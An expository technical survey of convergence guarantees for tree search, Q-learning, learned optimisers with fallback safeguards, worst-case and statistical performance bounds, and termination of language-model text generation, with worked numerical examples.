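A limit theorem does not by itself bound the error after 10,000 simulations. Suppose that one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another leads to 20 further choices between two options, which makes 1,048,576 possible endings. One ending has a reward of 1, and the rest have slightly different rewards close to zero. The second action is better because the right choices after it lead to the reward of 1. But 10,000 simulations can visit fewer than 1% of the endings. If the good ending is placed at random and nothing indicates where it is, the search has less than a 1% chance of finding it, and will otherwise recommend the wrong action. The estimates still converge to the right values eventually.

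A convergence rate is more useful, but it leaves out a constant factor. If the rate is n^(−1/2), the constant is 100 and all values lie between 0 and 1, the bound on the error after 10,000 simulations is 1, which already follows from the range of the values.

Cömer and colleagues explain how to calculate a number of simulations that is sufficient to reach a chosen accuracy with a chosen probability. The calculation needs an estimate of the gap between the best and second-best actions. One term in the limit from Shah and colleagues grows with the inverse square of this gap, so a gap ten times smaller makes that term a hundred times larger. Users rarely know the gap in advance because it depends on the values that the search is supposed to find. In tests on FrozenLake, a small grid world with slippery ice, the errors became smaller and less variable with more simulations. These results fit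 the theorem but don't show how many simulations another task needs.

Training a value estimate from the results of many searches takes even more samples. Shah and colleagues proved that a combination of tree search and nearest-neighbour learning can reduce the error to any chosen ε, using a number of samples roughly proportional to 1/ε^(d+4), where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. With ten dimensions, halving the error takes about 16,000 times as many samples. No method can do much better in general, because the proven minimum number of samples grows as 1/ε^(d+2).

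### Machine-checked theorems about reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act from the rewards it receives. Convergence proofs in this field are long and easy to get wrong. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) cites a peer-reviewed 2012 paper whose authors later acknowledged that one of its main results was false. Zhang therefore used Lean 4, a proof assistant, to check convergence proofs for two classic algorithms.

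One of them, Q-learning, keeps a table of estimates q(s, a) of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the program takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it updates the entry:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α (r + γ max q(s′, b) − q(s, a))

The maximum is over the actions b available in s′, and the step size α determines how far the estimate moves. The other algorithm, linear temporal-difference learning, uses a weighted sum of each state's features to estimate how good that state is under a given policy.

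Zhang proved that, with probability one, the Q-learning table converges to the optimal values. The weights in the other algorithm converge to a known solution, which is only an approximation if the features cannot represent the true values. The Q-learning theorem has conditions that exclude much of current practice:

| Condition in the theorem | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Finitely many states and actions, with a table entry for each pair | Estimates from a neural network |
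| Actions chosen by one fixed policy during training | A policy that changes as the estimates improve |
| A route from every state–action pair to every other, with no fixed cycle | States to which the program can never return |
| Step sizes of 1/(t + 2)^ν at step t, with ν between 2/3 and 1 | A constant step size |

The theorem for linear temporal-difference learning has similar conditions and also requires that no feature be a weighted sum of the others. The lower limit of 2/3 comes from the method of proof, and Zhang allows more step sizes when the samples are independent.

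The proof uses a variant of a supermartingale, z, which measures the squared distance between the current estimates and their limit. Zhang shows that, apart from complications caused by dependence between successive samples, the expected value of the next z is at most (1 − T)z + CT², where T is proportional to the step size and C is a constant. The first term shrinks the error, and the second allows for noise. The shrinking continues to have an effect if the step sizes add up to infinity, and the noise eventually dies out if their squares have a finite sum. Under both conditions, z tends to zero. Unlike a ranking supermartingale, z doesn't fall by a fixed minimum amount at each step, so the proof doesn't establish how many steps are needed for the estimates to be good enough. Zhang did not formalise convergence rates but expects them to be a fairly easy extension, and expects that covering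 changing policies would require major revisions to the proof.

### From convergence to a trained policy

The theorem applies only to the limit, but a trained policy comes from a table that was updated only finitely many times. Suppose that an action usually brings a small reward but leads, once in 10,000 tries, to a state with a penalty so large that the action is a bad choice on average. After 5,000 tries, there is about a 61% chance that the program has never reached the bad state. In that case, the table rates the action highly, and a policy that follows the table will take it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because continued training would correct the estimate.

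Waiting until the table almost stops changing doesn't solve this problem, because the step sizes in the theorem shrink towards zero, which makes the updates small whether or not the estimates are accurate.

An older algorithm, value iteration, does have a reliable stopping rule. It makes no random choices, because it starts from known transition probabilities and recalculates the value of every state on each pass. In *CertRL*, Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2020) proved in Coq that it converges. They point out that real programs almost always stop at a cutoff or when the changes become small, so they also proved that n passes give the best achievable value for a task of n steps. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ, so if γ is 0.9 and the last pass changed no value by more than 0.01, the result is within 0.09 of the true values.

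A similar calculation can check a finished Q-learning table, however the program produced it, so no theorem about training is needed. If one exact pass would change no entry by more than 0.01, every entry is within 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1 of its optimal value. But the check requires the transition probabilities, and people often use Q-learning because they don't know them.

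## How can a learned optimiser be made to converge?

There are two main ways to make a learned optimiser converge. One is to test each step the network proposes and replace any that fails with a step from a proven method. The other is to design the update rule so that the learned part shrinks towards zero, whatever weights training produces. Both prevent divergence under stated conditions, but neither guarantees that the learned part makes the method faster.

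### Training on short runs

Gradient descent, the standard hand-designed method, lowers a function f by moving from x to x − η∇f(x). The gradient ∇f(x) points in the direction in which f rises fastest, and η is the step size. A learned optimiser replaces some or all of this formula with a network. Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, started from a learned optimiser with only 197 weights. It uses the same network to update every parameter of the model being trained. The network's inputs include the parameter's value, its gradient and running averages of past gradients, and its output is a change to the parameter.

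To train the network, developers run it on a sample problem for a fixed number of steps and add up the losses (the values of f) at each step. They adjust the network's weights to reduce that sum, then repeat, often on many problems. Harrison and colleagues used runs of 2,000 steps. Longer runs take more computation, and the training signal becomes very noisy if the runs are unstable.

Nothing after step 2,000 affects the sum. Suppose the rule multiplies the error in one direction by 1.001 at every step. An error of 0.001 grows to about 0.007 in 2,000 steps, which barely affects the loss. After 50,000 steps, the error is about 5 × 10^18.

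An unfamiliar problem can cause divergence much sooner. Suppose training on f(x) = x²/2 produced the rule "subtract 0.9 times the gradient". The gradient is x, so each step leaves a tenth of the error. On f(x) = 3x²/2 the gradient is 3x, and the same rule multiplies x by −1.7 at every step.

Harrison and colleagues analysed simple rules of this kind on quadratic functions, where each direction has its own multiplier and the run diverges if any multiplier is larger than 1 in absolute value. They proved that adding an ordinary gradient step can correct a learned rule that moves uphill in some direction, provided that the combined step doesn't overshoot. They also built an optimiser called STAR, which adds a step from hand-designed methods and keeps the learned step small. STAR stayed stable for nearly 100 times the training length, while the original network diverged on longer runs and on new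 tasks. The theorem covers only quadratic functions, so the evidence for neural networks is experimental.

Later learned optimisers work over longer runs. The optimiser in *Celo* (2025) was trained on runs of up to 5,000 steps and still performed well on runs of 10,000. Its successor in *Celo2* (2026) ran for 50,000 steps, 25 times its training length, and also trained a language model a million times larger than its training tasks. But Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, report that training methods still favour early steps, while errors accumulate and make later steps more likely to diverge. They start some training runs from saved late states and initially train the network to imitate a hand-designed optimiser. With this training, Celo2 beat AdamW and Muon, both strong hand-designed optimisers, on language models with 30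 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon did better at 1.3 billion. These tests show that divergence has become easier to avoid, but they don't rule it out on a longer run or another problem.

### Safe-L2O

*Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization* (Heaton, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents Safe-L2O, a method that converges however badly the network performs. It applies to convex functions, for which any local minimum is also a global minimum.

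The method needs a fallback T, which is one step of a proven algorithm such as gradient descent. T leaves a point unchanged exactly when the point is a solution, so the distance between x and T(x), called the residual, is zero only at solutions. A program can compute the residual without knowing where the solutions are. It also keeps a threshold, which starts as the residual of the first point. Each iteration has four steps:

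1. The network proposes a point y.
2. The program computes the residual of y.
3. If the residual is at most a fixed fraction of the threshold, the program moves to y. Otherwise, it moves from the current point x to T(x).
4. The program updates the threshold.

Heaton and colleagues allow several ways to update the threshold. The simplest resets it to the residual of the new point if that residual passes the test in step 3, whether the point came from the network or from the fallback. Suppose that T(x) = 0.5x, so the solution is 0 and the residual of any point is half its distance from 0. With a start at 8 and a fraction of 0.9, a run could go like this:

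| Current point | Threshold | Largest residual allowed | Proposal | Residual of proposal | Next point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 3.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 (proposal) |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | −3 | 1.5 | 0.5 (fallback) |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 (fallback) |

The last proposal would leave the program where it is, so the fraction must be less than 1 to force progress.

Other update rules are more lenient. If the threshold after the first iteration were the average of the first two residuals, 4 and 0.5, it would be 2.25. The largest residual allowed would then be 2.025, so the program would accept −3. Heaton and colleagues permit this because some learned methods reach a better final answer by getting worse for a few steps.

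### Why Safe-L2O converges

The proof needs the following conditions:

- The problem has a solution, and T leaves exactly the solutions unchanged.
- T is "averaged", meaning that it moves part of the way from x to Q(x), where Q never moves two points further apart. Q alone might not converge. For example, Q(x) = −x jumps back and forth forever, but moving halfway to −x reaches 0 at once.
- The residual grows without limit far from the origin. Heaton and colleagues also give a weaker version of this condition.
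- If infinitely many proposals pass the test, the threshold tends to zero. The rule in the table ensures this, because each pass reduces the threshold to at most 0.9 of its previous value.

Suppose first that the program accepts only finitely many proposals. After the last one, it takes only fallback steps, and the fallback converges from any starting point.

Suppose instead that it accepts infinitely many points. The threshold then tends to zero, and so do the residuals of the accepted points. Residuals are large far away, so points with small residuals lie within a bounded region. Inside that region, only points close to a solution have residuals close to zero. The accepted points therefore get arbitrarily close to the set of solutions. The fallback steps between them don't move the iterates away again, because an averaged step never increases the distance to any solution.

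The argument holds however the network chooses its proposals. If there are several solutions, though, it shows only that the distance to the nearest one tends to zero, so the program could keep moving from one solution to another.

The theorem also puts no limit on how much the network can slow convergence. For example, f(x, y) = (x² + 0.01y²)/2 is steep in x and nearly flat in y. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 moves (x, y) to (0.5x, 0.995y). At the starting point (1, 0), the residual is 0.5 and the largest residual allowed is 0.45. A proposal of (0, 80) has a residual of 0.4, so the program accepts it, and the distance from the minimum grows from 1 to 80. The fallback then needs about 870 steps to get back to a distance of 1, whereas without the network it would have halved the distance at every step.

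### A safeguard that compares losses

*A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers* (Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl, 2022) uses a more direct test. The program computes both the learned step and the fallback step, and takes whichever gives the lower loss. In the last example, the fallback step would give a loss of 0.125 and the learned step a loss of 32, so this safeguard rejects the learned step.

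The residual test can also accept a proposal that the loss-based safeguard rejects. In the second row of the table, a proposal of 0.6 would have a residual of 0.3 and pass the residual test. But if f(x) = x²/2, the proposal's loss is 0.18 and the fallback's is 0.125, so the loss-based safeguard would take the fallback step.

Vítků and colleagues prove convergence for functions whose curvature lies between two positive limits, μ and L. With a step size λ below 2/L, one gradient step multiplies the excess loss (the loss minus its minimum) by at most

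1 − 2μλ(1 − λL/2)

For f(x) = x²/2 and λ = 0.5, this factor is 1/4. The program takes a learned step only if its loss is lower still, so the same factor applies to every step, and the excess loss tends to zero. (The paper prints a different factor, which doesn't follow from its own inequality when μ is small, but convergence doesn't depend on the exact value.)

This proof requires the true loss. When the loss is an average over a large dataset, computing it at every step would be too slow, so Vítků and colleagues estimated it from 10 small batches of data. Near a minimum the two candidates have almost equal losses, so errors in the estimates can make the program choose the wrong one. In one test the method began to drift after about 20,000 steps, and larger samples corrected this. Vítků and colleagues also let each optimiser take 10 steps before comparing them, because their learned optimiser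 usually raised the loss at first and a comparison at every step could have rejected it before it became useful.

### How often does the fallback take over?

If the network's proposals are always bad, the safeguard rejects all of them, and the program takes only the steps of the proven fallback method but still has to run the network. The convergence theorem holds even then, so experiments are needed to find out whether the learned steps help at all.

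| Test | Safeguard | Use of the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering sparse signals, unfamiliar data | Residual | Only at steps 2, 7 and 12 |
| A related sparse problem, unfamiliar data | Residual | About half of the test problems at step 3, none at step 7 |
| Least squares with non-negative variables | Residual | Never |
| Small network on handwritten digits, as in training | Loss | Mainly after about 1,000 steps |
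| Image networks of an unfamiliar type, unfamiliar images | Loss | From the start, or almost |

The first three tests come from Heaton and colleagues. On data like their training data, the learned methods reduced computation by several orders of magnitude. On unfamiliar data, some of them diverged without the safeguard and converged with it. These are favourable cases, because each network was designed for one type of convex problem.

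The experiments also depended on the fallback because the networks had only a fixed number of steps, each with its own weights. In an image-denoising experiment, there were 20. After those steps, the program used the fallback alone. Since the fallback converges from any starting point, the program would have converged in the limit even if it had accepted every learned step. The practical value of the acceptance test was in preventing the learned steps from leaving the fallback with a very bad starting point.

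The last two tests, from Vítků and colleagues, involved training neural networks. When the task matched the optimiser's training, the learned steps made rapid early progress, and the fallback took over once they began to diverge. On the unfamiliar image networks, the combined method performed almost exactly like its fallback, a basic form of gradient descent. The objection was therefore correct for unfamiliar problems in these tests, although the safeguard did prevent the divergence that occurred when the learned optimiser ran alone. The exception was a small network that had to separate two spirals of points, where the combined method did much better than either the learned optimiser or the fallback alone.

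Vítků and colleagues also tried the residual safeguard on the image networks, where it diverged. They describe it as guaranteed to converge eventually even on these networks, but Heaton and colleagues' theorem applies only to convex problems, and the networks' loss is not convex.

### Building convergence into the update rule

The second remedy keeps the proven step in every iteration and adds a learned correction that must shrink. Martin, in *Learning to optimize with convergence guarantees*, gives a version for smooth functions, convex or not, whose values have a lower limit. Smooth here means that the gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. The rule is

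x_{t+1} = x_t − η∇f(x_t) + v_t

where η is less than 1/β and v_t is the learned correction at step t. If the squares of the corrections have a finite sum, the squares of the gradients do too, so the gradients tend to zero. Corrections of size 1/(t + 1) qualify, but corrections of size 1/√(t + 1) don't.

A stronger condition on the corrections gives a stronger result. Martin, Manchester and Furieri (2025), in *Learning to Optimize with Guarantees*, study linear convergence, which means that the distance to the nearest solution after t steps is at most

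p(t) × γ^t × (distance at the start)

where γ is less than 1 and p is a polynomial. They start from a proven method that multiplies the distance by at most γ at every step, and allow any correction whose size is at most a polynomial times γ^t. The new method still converges linearly with the same γ, although the polynomial may have a higher degree.

Take the method x → 0.5x again, starting from 8, and let the correction at step t be at most 3 × 0.5^t in size. The network's first correction can be −3, which moves x from 8 to 1 instead of 4. Moving next to −3 would require a correction of −3.5, but the limit is now 1.5, so x can get no further than −1. Even with the worst allowed corrections, the distance from 0 after t steps is at most 0.5^t × (8 + 6t), which is about 0.0001 after 20 steps.

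To enforce the limit, Martin and colleagues pass the network's output through a function whose values lie between −1 and 1, then multiply the result by a polynomial in t and by γ^t. The optimiser converges however training changes the network and the polynomial's coefficients, so it doesn't need to test or reject steps.

A converse also holds if the proven method isn't too sensitive to small changes in x. Every "regular" algorithm that converges linearly with the same γ can then be written in this form with some choice of corrections. An algorithm is regular if its steps shrink at the rate γ^t, which excludes one that keeps jumping between solutions. However, a particular network may be unable to represent the best corrections, and training may fail to find them.

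### Which functions does the characterisation cover?

For gradient descent, the result covers smooth functions that satisfy the restricted secant inequality. Let x* be the solution nearest to x, and d the distance between them. The inequality requires, for some fixed c > 0 and every x,

∇f(x) · (x − x*) ≥ c d²

In other words, the downhill direction always points sufficiently towards the nearest solution. Smoothness also limits the length of the gradient to βd. After one gradient step, the squared distance is therefore at most

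(1 − 2ηc + η²β²) d²

With η = c/β², the bracket equals 1 − c²/β², so the distance shrinks by at least a fixed factor.

This class includes all smooth, strongly convex functions and some non-convex ones. Martin and colleagues give similar results for certain non-smooth convex functions and for strongly convex problems with linear constraints. In the constrained case, the correction must also keep each point within the constraints. Nesterov's accelerated method can temporarily move away from the solution, so Martin and colleagues allow a correction only once every N steps, and the guaranteed rate is slightly slower.

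Users must know c and β, or safe bounds on them, to choose the step size and γ. Knowing them is realistic for a controller that solves nearly the same problem many times a second, which is one of Martin and colleagues' examples. For a large neural network, these constants are usually unknown, and the inequality may not hold at all.

Martin and colleagues say safeguards may be conservative because they fall back on classical steps. Their own rule is restrictive in a different way. It requires the network's influence to fade on a fixed schedule, even when the network's proposals are excellent, whereas a safeguard can accept a good proposal at any time.

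Without forced shrinkage, a learned method may stop short of the solution. If each step halves x but adds an error of up to 0.1, x is only guaranteed to end up within about 0.2 of zero. Häusner, Rudzusika and colleagues (2026), in *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling*, prove a similar result for a method that uses networks to approximately solve a series of smaller problems. The method converges to the optimum if the networks' errors tend to zero, but if the errors only stay bounded, the guarantee covers only a region around the optimum. They acknowledge that they cannot guarantee vanishing errors, and instead bound the expected result after a fixed number of steps.

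### When to stop, and at what kind of point

A learned optimiser that converges still needs a stopping rule to terminate. With Safe-L2O, the program can stop once the residual of the current point is below a chosen tolerance. The distance to the solutions tends to zero, and the residual is never more than twice that distance, so the program must eventually stop. It is then totally correct for the specification "return a point whose residual is below the tolerance".

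The tolerance doesn't directly limit the distance to a solution. If each fallback step multiplies the distance by at most some c below 1, the distance is at most the residual divided by 1 − c, as in the calculation for checking a Q-learning table. For the nearly flat function above, c is 0.995, so a residual of 0.01 allows a distance of 2. If no such c is known, a small residual gives no numerical limit on the distance.

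On non-convex functions, the method may also converge to a point that is not the global minimum. Martin's first result guarantees that the gradient tends to zero, but this happens on the approach to any stationary point (a point where the gradient is zero). The function x⁴/4 + x³/3 − x² has three stationary points: a global minimum at −2, with a value of about −2.67, a local maximum at 0, and a local minimum at 1, with a value of about −0.42. Gradient descent with small steps from 0.5 approaches 1, and a test for a small gradient would accept that point.

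When the loss is not convex, the inequalities given by Vítků and colleagues show only that the gradient tends to zero. Each step lowers the loss by at least a fixed multiple of the squared gradient, and the loss has a lower limit. This does not establish their remark that the safeguard reaches a local minimum, since the gradient is also zero at a local maximum and at a saddle point, which is a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others. The restricted secant inequality rules out both, because under it the distance to the nearest solution is zero wherever the gradient is zero.

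## What can be guaranteed about a learned optimiser after a fixed number of steps?

Two methods give guarantees after a fixed number of steps. A worst-case certificate puts an upper limit on the error after, say, 20 steps on every function in a stated class. A statistical bound puts an upper limit on how often the optimiser will fail on new problems from the same source as a test sample. So far, certificates work only for optimisers with simple update formulas and a few dozen steps. Statistical bounds apply much more widely, but they give no assurance about any single problem.

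A limit theorem doesn't provide either guarantee. A drone's controller may have only milliseconds to solve each problem, so it stops after a fixed number of steps and uses the result. In the last section's example, Safe-L2O accepted a first proposal 80 units from the minimum. It is certain to converge, but after 19 fallback steps it would still be about 73 units away at step 20. Methods that converge by construction can have a bound at every step, but only if users know all the constants in it.

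### The worst function for one gradient step

Performance estimation, which Drori and Teboulle published in 2014, turns the search for an algorithm's worst case into an optimisation problem that a computer can solve. The user fixes the algorithm, the number of steps and a class of functions, then looks for the function in that class on which the algorithm's final error is largest.

The class contains infinitely many functions, but gradient descent uses only the gradients at the points it visits. We can therefore search over just the positions, function values and gradients at those points and at the solution, allowing only combinations that some function in the class could have produced.

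For example, take all functions whose curvature lies between 1 and 3, in any number of dimensions, and one gradient step of size η. Let the start be at distance 1 from the minimum, let d be the vector from the minimum to the start, and let g be the gradient at the start. The squared distance after the step is

1 − 2ηp + η²s

where p is the inner product of g and d, and s is the squared length of g. Only p and s are unknown, and they must meet two conditions:

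- s ≥ p², because d has length 1.
- s ≤ 4p − 3, which follows from the limits on the curvature.

These conditions force p to lie between 1 and 3. For a given p, the squared distance is largest when s = 4p − 3, which makes it 1 − 3η² + (4η² − 2η)p. This is linear in p, so its maximum is at p = 1 or p = 3. The worst case is the larger of (1 − η)² and (1 − 3η)². The functions x²/2 and 3x²/2 reach these two values, so no better bound is possible.

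The squared distance falls to at most 0.25 with η = 0.5, but can rise to 2.89 with η = 0.9, the step size that diverged on 3x²/2 in the last section. Performance estimation finds that function even if nobody thought to test it.

For longer runs, the unknowns are the function values and all the inner products between the positions and gradients, and the conditions link every pair of points. This gives a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard software can solve numerically. Its size grows with the number of steps but doesn't depend on the number of variables in the original problem.

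Analysing the whole run at once also allows for steps that can move away from the minimum on their own but improve the overall result. On quadratic functions with curvature between 1 and 3, two steps of size 0.5 leave at most 0.25 of the original distance to the minimum. Steps of 0.37 and 0.77 leave at most about 0.145, although a step of 0.77 on its own can increase the distance by 31%. A safeguard that requires progress at every step could therefore reject the better pair.

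### Learning momentum under a worst-case penalty

Sambharya, Bok and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness*, built performance estimation into training. They started from accelerated gradient descent, which takes a gradient step and then adds momentum, a small extra move in the direction of its latest progress. Nesterov's classic version sets the momentum by a formula designed for all smooth convex functions. Sambharya and colleagues instead learned a step size and a momentum value for each step, so a 20-step optimiser has only 40 learned numbers. These numbers are the same for every problem, so performance estimation can treat them as constants. It could not do this if a neural network computed each step from the current point.

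The certificate is a number γ such that, for every function in the class, the error after the last learned step is at most γ times the squared initial distance to a solution. Training minimises

average loss on the training problems + 10 × (excess of γ over a target)²

where the excess is zero if γ is below the target. Each training update solves one semidefinite program and calculates how γ would respond to small changes in the learned numbers. The penalty encourages γ to reach the target but doesn't force it to, so Sambharya and colleagues solve one more program after training to find the final value.

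They trained each optimiser on only 10 problems and tested it on 1,000 new ones. The largest budget was 40 learned steps, after which the program continued with the unlearned method. The table gives the average number of steps needed to reach an error of 0.0001, or 0.001 for the quadcopter:

| Test | Unlearned method | Learned, no penalty | Learned, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling two handwritten digits apart | 484 (γ = 0.011) | 31 (no finite γ) | 101 (γ = 0.219) |
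| Recovering sparse signals | 60 (γ = 0.010) | 22 (no finite γ) | 29 (γ = 0.100) |
| Least squares with non-negative variables | 45 (γ = 3.06) | 18 (no finite γ) | 36 (γ = 0.692) |
| Steering a quadcopter | 3,532 (γ = 0.071) | 26 (γ = 2.15) | 19 (γ = 0.099) |
| Tracking a vehicle | 328 (γ = 0.071) | 31 (γ = 0.202) | 30 (γ = 0.060) |

The tests measure error differently, so values of γ are not comparable between rows. In the last two rows, the distance measure also depends on some of the learned numbers, so even comparisons within a row are rough.

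The penalised optimisers needed fewer steps than the unlearned methods in every test. In the first two tests, their worst-case guarantees were weaker than that of Nesterov's method. Loosening the target in the digit test cut the average number of steps from 101 to 39 but raised γ to 0.772. In the least-squares test, the learned optimiser needed fewer steps than Nesterov's method and also had a stronger guarantee. Nesterov's γ of 3.06 allows the squared distance from the solution to triple, while the learned optimiser's γ guarantees that it will fall.

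Sambharya and colleagues also tested the sparse-signal optimisers on signals with three times the variance of the training signals. Without the penalty, the learned optimisers ended with errors at least 100 million times larger than at the start. With it, the error after 30 steps was about a sixth of the error from Nesterov's method.

### How many new problems will fail?

Sambharya and Stellato (2025), in *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers*, bound the failure rate instead of the worst error. The user chooses a number of steps, an error measure and a tolerance. A run fails if its error after that many steps is not below the tolerance. The user then runs the optimiser on N problems drawn independently from some source and finds the proportion q that fail. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true failure rate for that source is no higher than the largest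 p for which

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ log(2/δ)/N

The left side measures how far the observed rate q is from a possible true rate p. The right side shrinks as N grows, so a larger sample rules out more values of p. For an optimiser that always stops after 20 steps, the formula gives these bounds with 95% confidence:

| Problems tested | Failures | Bound on the true failure rate |
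|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 10.0% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 4.7% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.37% |

As the last row shows, the bound stays above zero even if no run fails. A worst-case theorem can give a bound of exactly zero after enough steps, so Sambharya and Stellato recommend using whichever bound is lower.

They applied the method to two unlearned solvers. For sharpening blurred images, they estimated a worst-case bound of 80,932 steps to bring the residual below 0.01. With 1,000 sample images, the statistical bound was 508 steps for 99% of problems, and the solver needed 320. For vehicle tracking, the estimated worst-case bound was about 64 million steps, and the statistical bound was 162. The worst-case figures are estimates because they use initial distances inferred from the samples.

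The gap exists partly because the statistical bound need not hold for the hardest 1% of problems, and partly because the worst-case formulas also cover functions that never arise in these applications. Performance estimation helped little here, since it took nearly 59 minutes to certify 70 steps and the result was within 6% of the ordinary worst-case bound.

### When the sample was also used for training

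This bound requires a sample of problems that played no part in designing the optimiser. Training can adapt an optimiser to its training problems, so its failure rate on them may be lower than its true failure rate. The simplest remedy is to freeze the trained optimiser and count its failures on fresh problems, so that the same formula applies.

Sambharya and Stellato instead reuse the training problems and add a margin that depends on how far training moved the weights. They use an approach called PAC-Bayes, in which the optimiser draws its weights at random from a probability distribution. They fix the centre of one distribution, the prior, before training, and training produces another, the posterior. Apart from some smaller terms, the right side of the inequality becomes

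(D + log(2√N/δ))/N

where D measures how different the two distributions are. If training moves the average value of a weight by m standard deviations without changing its spread, that weight adds m²/2 to D.

Suppose there are 50,000 training problems, no run fails, and every weight moves by one standard deviation. With 20 weights, D is 10 and the bound on the failure rate is about 0.04%. With 3.9 million weights, D is almost 2 million and the bound is practically 100%, which is useless.

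Sambharya and Stellato tested four learned methods for recovering sparse signals in 10 steps. The table shows the squared error as a percentage of the signal's squared size. In each case, 90% of problems have an error no larger than the figure given:

| Method | Learned weights | Observed error | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISTA (unlearned) | None | 69% | – |
| LISTA | 3.9 million | 79% | 100% |
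| TiLISTA | 131,092 | 0.14% | 0.63% |
| ALISTA | 20 | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| GLISTA | 50 | 0.012% | 0.016% |

LISTA learns separate matrices for every step. The training objective was the bound itself, and Sambharya and Stellato attribute LISTA's poor results to its large margin, which made the bound hard to minimise. TiLISTA also has many weights, but most belong to one matrix, and its prior was centred on a good matrix calculated in advance. Its weights therefore didn't need to move far, and the bound depends more on how far the weights move than on how many there are.

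The guarantee applies to an average over both problems and random draws of the weights. An engineer who draws one set of weights and keeps it has no guarantee for that set unless a test on fresh problems provides one.

### How the two guarantees fail

A worst-case certificate covers every problem in its class, including any that an adversary chooses, but it doesn't apply outside the class. For functions with curvature between 1 and 3, 20 gradient steps of size 0.5 reduce the distance from the minimum by a factor of at least a million. On a function with curvature 5, each step multiplies the error by −1.5, so after 20 steps the error is about 3,300 times larger.

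In the sparse-signal tests, only the measurements change between problems and the curvature limits stay the same, so every new problem belongs to the class. In the digit test, the curvature depends on the images, and Sambharya and colleagues took their upper limit from the training problems, so the curvature for a new set of images could exceed it. A program could calculate a curvature limit for each new set before the run and reject any set outside the class.

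The certificate also requires a solution at a finite distance. This condition probably fails in the digit test, which has 200 images and 785 variables. With so many variables, some setting almost certainly separates the two digits perfectly, and scaling it up keeps lowering the loss without ever reaching a minimum.

The statistical bound assumes nothing about curvature or convexity, but it requires new problems to come from the same source as the sample, and nobody can confirm that by examining a single problem. Control tasks can break this condition because each action affects the next problem. Suppose the 30 failures in 1,000 tests all came from one rare kind of problem on which the optimiser always fails. If half of all new problems are of this kind, the optimiser will fail at least half the time, although the 4.7% bound still applies to the old source.

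The bound also doesn't limit how bad a failure can be. A run that just misses the tolerance and a run that diverges both count as one failure. So it can be useful to have both guarantees for the same optimiser, with a certificate to limit how bad a failure can be and a sample to estimate how often the optimiser misses the tolerance.

### Proving that training will help

Both methods assess an existing optimiser, and neither shows in advance that training will produce a good one. *Learning Provably Improves the Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Song, Lin and Xu, 2025) proves that training will do so, but only for problems of the form "minimise ½‖Mx − y‖²" with more unknowns than equations and no redundant equations, so an exact solution always exists. Ordinary gradient descent would use a step size of 1/β, where β is an upper limit on the curvature. The learned optimiser's network multiplies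 this step size by a number between 0 and 2, computed separately for each coordinate at each step.

Before training, the optimiser has the same guarantee as gradient descent, which is that its loss after T steps is at most β/T times the squared initial distance. After k rounds of training, the bound becomes

r_k × (β/T) × (squared initial distance)

where r_k shrinks geometrically as k grows. With T fixed at 20, enough training can therefore make the loss after 20 steps as small as anyone likes.

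However, the loss in this theorem is the total over the training problems, so the theorem doesn't cover new ones. The proof also requires a very wide layer, so that the network's weights barely move during training and it behaves much like a simpler, nearly linear model. The width must be on the order of the number of training problems times the number of unknowns in each. For 1,000 problems with 500 unknowns each, that is about 500,000 units, before any constant factor. By contrast, the learned optimiser that Harrison and colleagues started from had 197 weights in total.

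Song and colleagues criticise earlier convergence proofs for assuming conditions that training doesn't enforce. One proof requires every coordinate to have the same sign as in the solution at every step, and they found that trained networks often violated its conditions, especially in early steps. Their own theorem avoids such assumptions about the trained weights, but it covers only least-squares problems, not the non-convex losses that arise in training neural networks. Direct methods can also solve least-squares problems, though they need more computation when the problems are large. In tests on synthetic least-squares problems, Song and colleagues report results about 50% better than gradient descent.

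## Does a model that decides for itself when to stop always stop?

A language model can generate text forever even if it assigns a reasonable probability to ending the text at every step. For the standard architecture, a theorem guarantees that text sampled directly from the model's probabilities will end. But most programs adjust those probabilities before choosing each token, and some adjustments remove the guarantee. A limit on the number of tokens restores it, but may cut the text off before the answer.

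A language model generates text one token at a time. On each pass, the network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a separate program chooses one and adds it to the text. The text is finished when the program chooses the end token, which is also in the vocabulary. The whole generation is a program with random choices, in which each pass halts but the number of passes depends on when the end token is chosen.

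### Tight models

A language model is tight if its text ends with probability one, which is almost-sure termination applied to text. Tightness depends on how the end token's probability changes as the text grows. In the simplest case, it depends only on the step number t:

| End-token probability at step t | Unfinished after 10 tokens | Unfinished after 1,000 tokens | Never end | Expected length |
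|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.004% | 0% | 100 tokens |
| 1/(t + 1) | 9% | 0.1% | 0% | Infinite |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 55% | 50.05% | 50% | Infinite |

In the first row, the chance of passing 1,000 steps is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. In the second row, the chance of passing n steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × n/(n + 1), which equals 1/(n + 1) and tends to zero. The expected length is the sum of these chances, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. In the third row, the chance of passing n steps is (n + 2)/(2n + 2). This approaches 1/2 as n grows, so half of all runs continue forever, even though each step has some chance of being the last.

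Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) give the general rule in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, and credit an earlier version to Meister and colleagues. A model is tight if and only if its end-token probabilities add up to infinity or one of them equals 1. They add up to infinity in the first two rows and to about 0.64 in the third.

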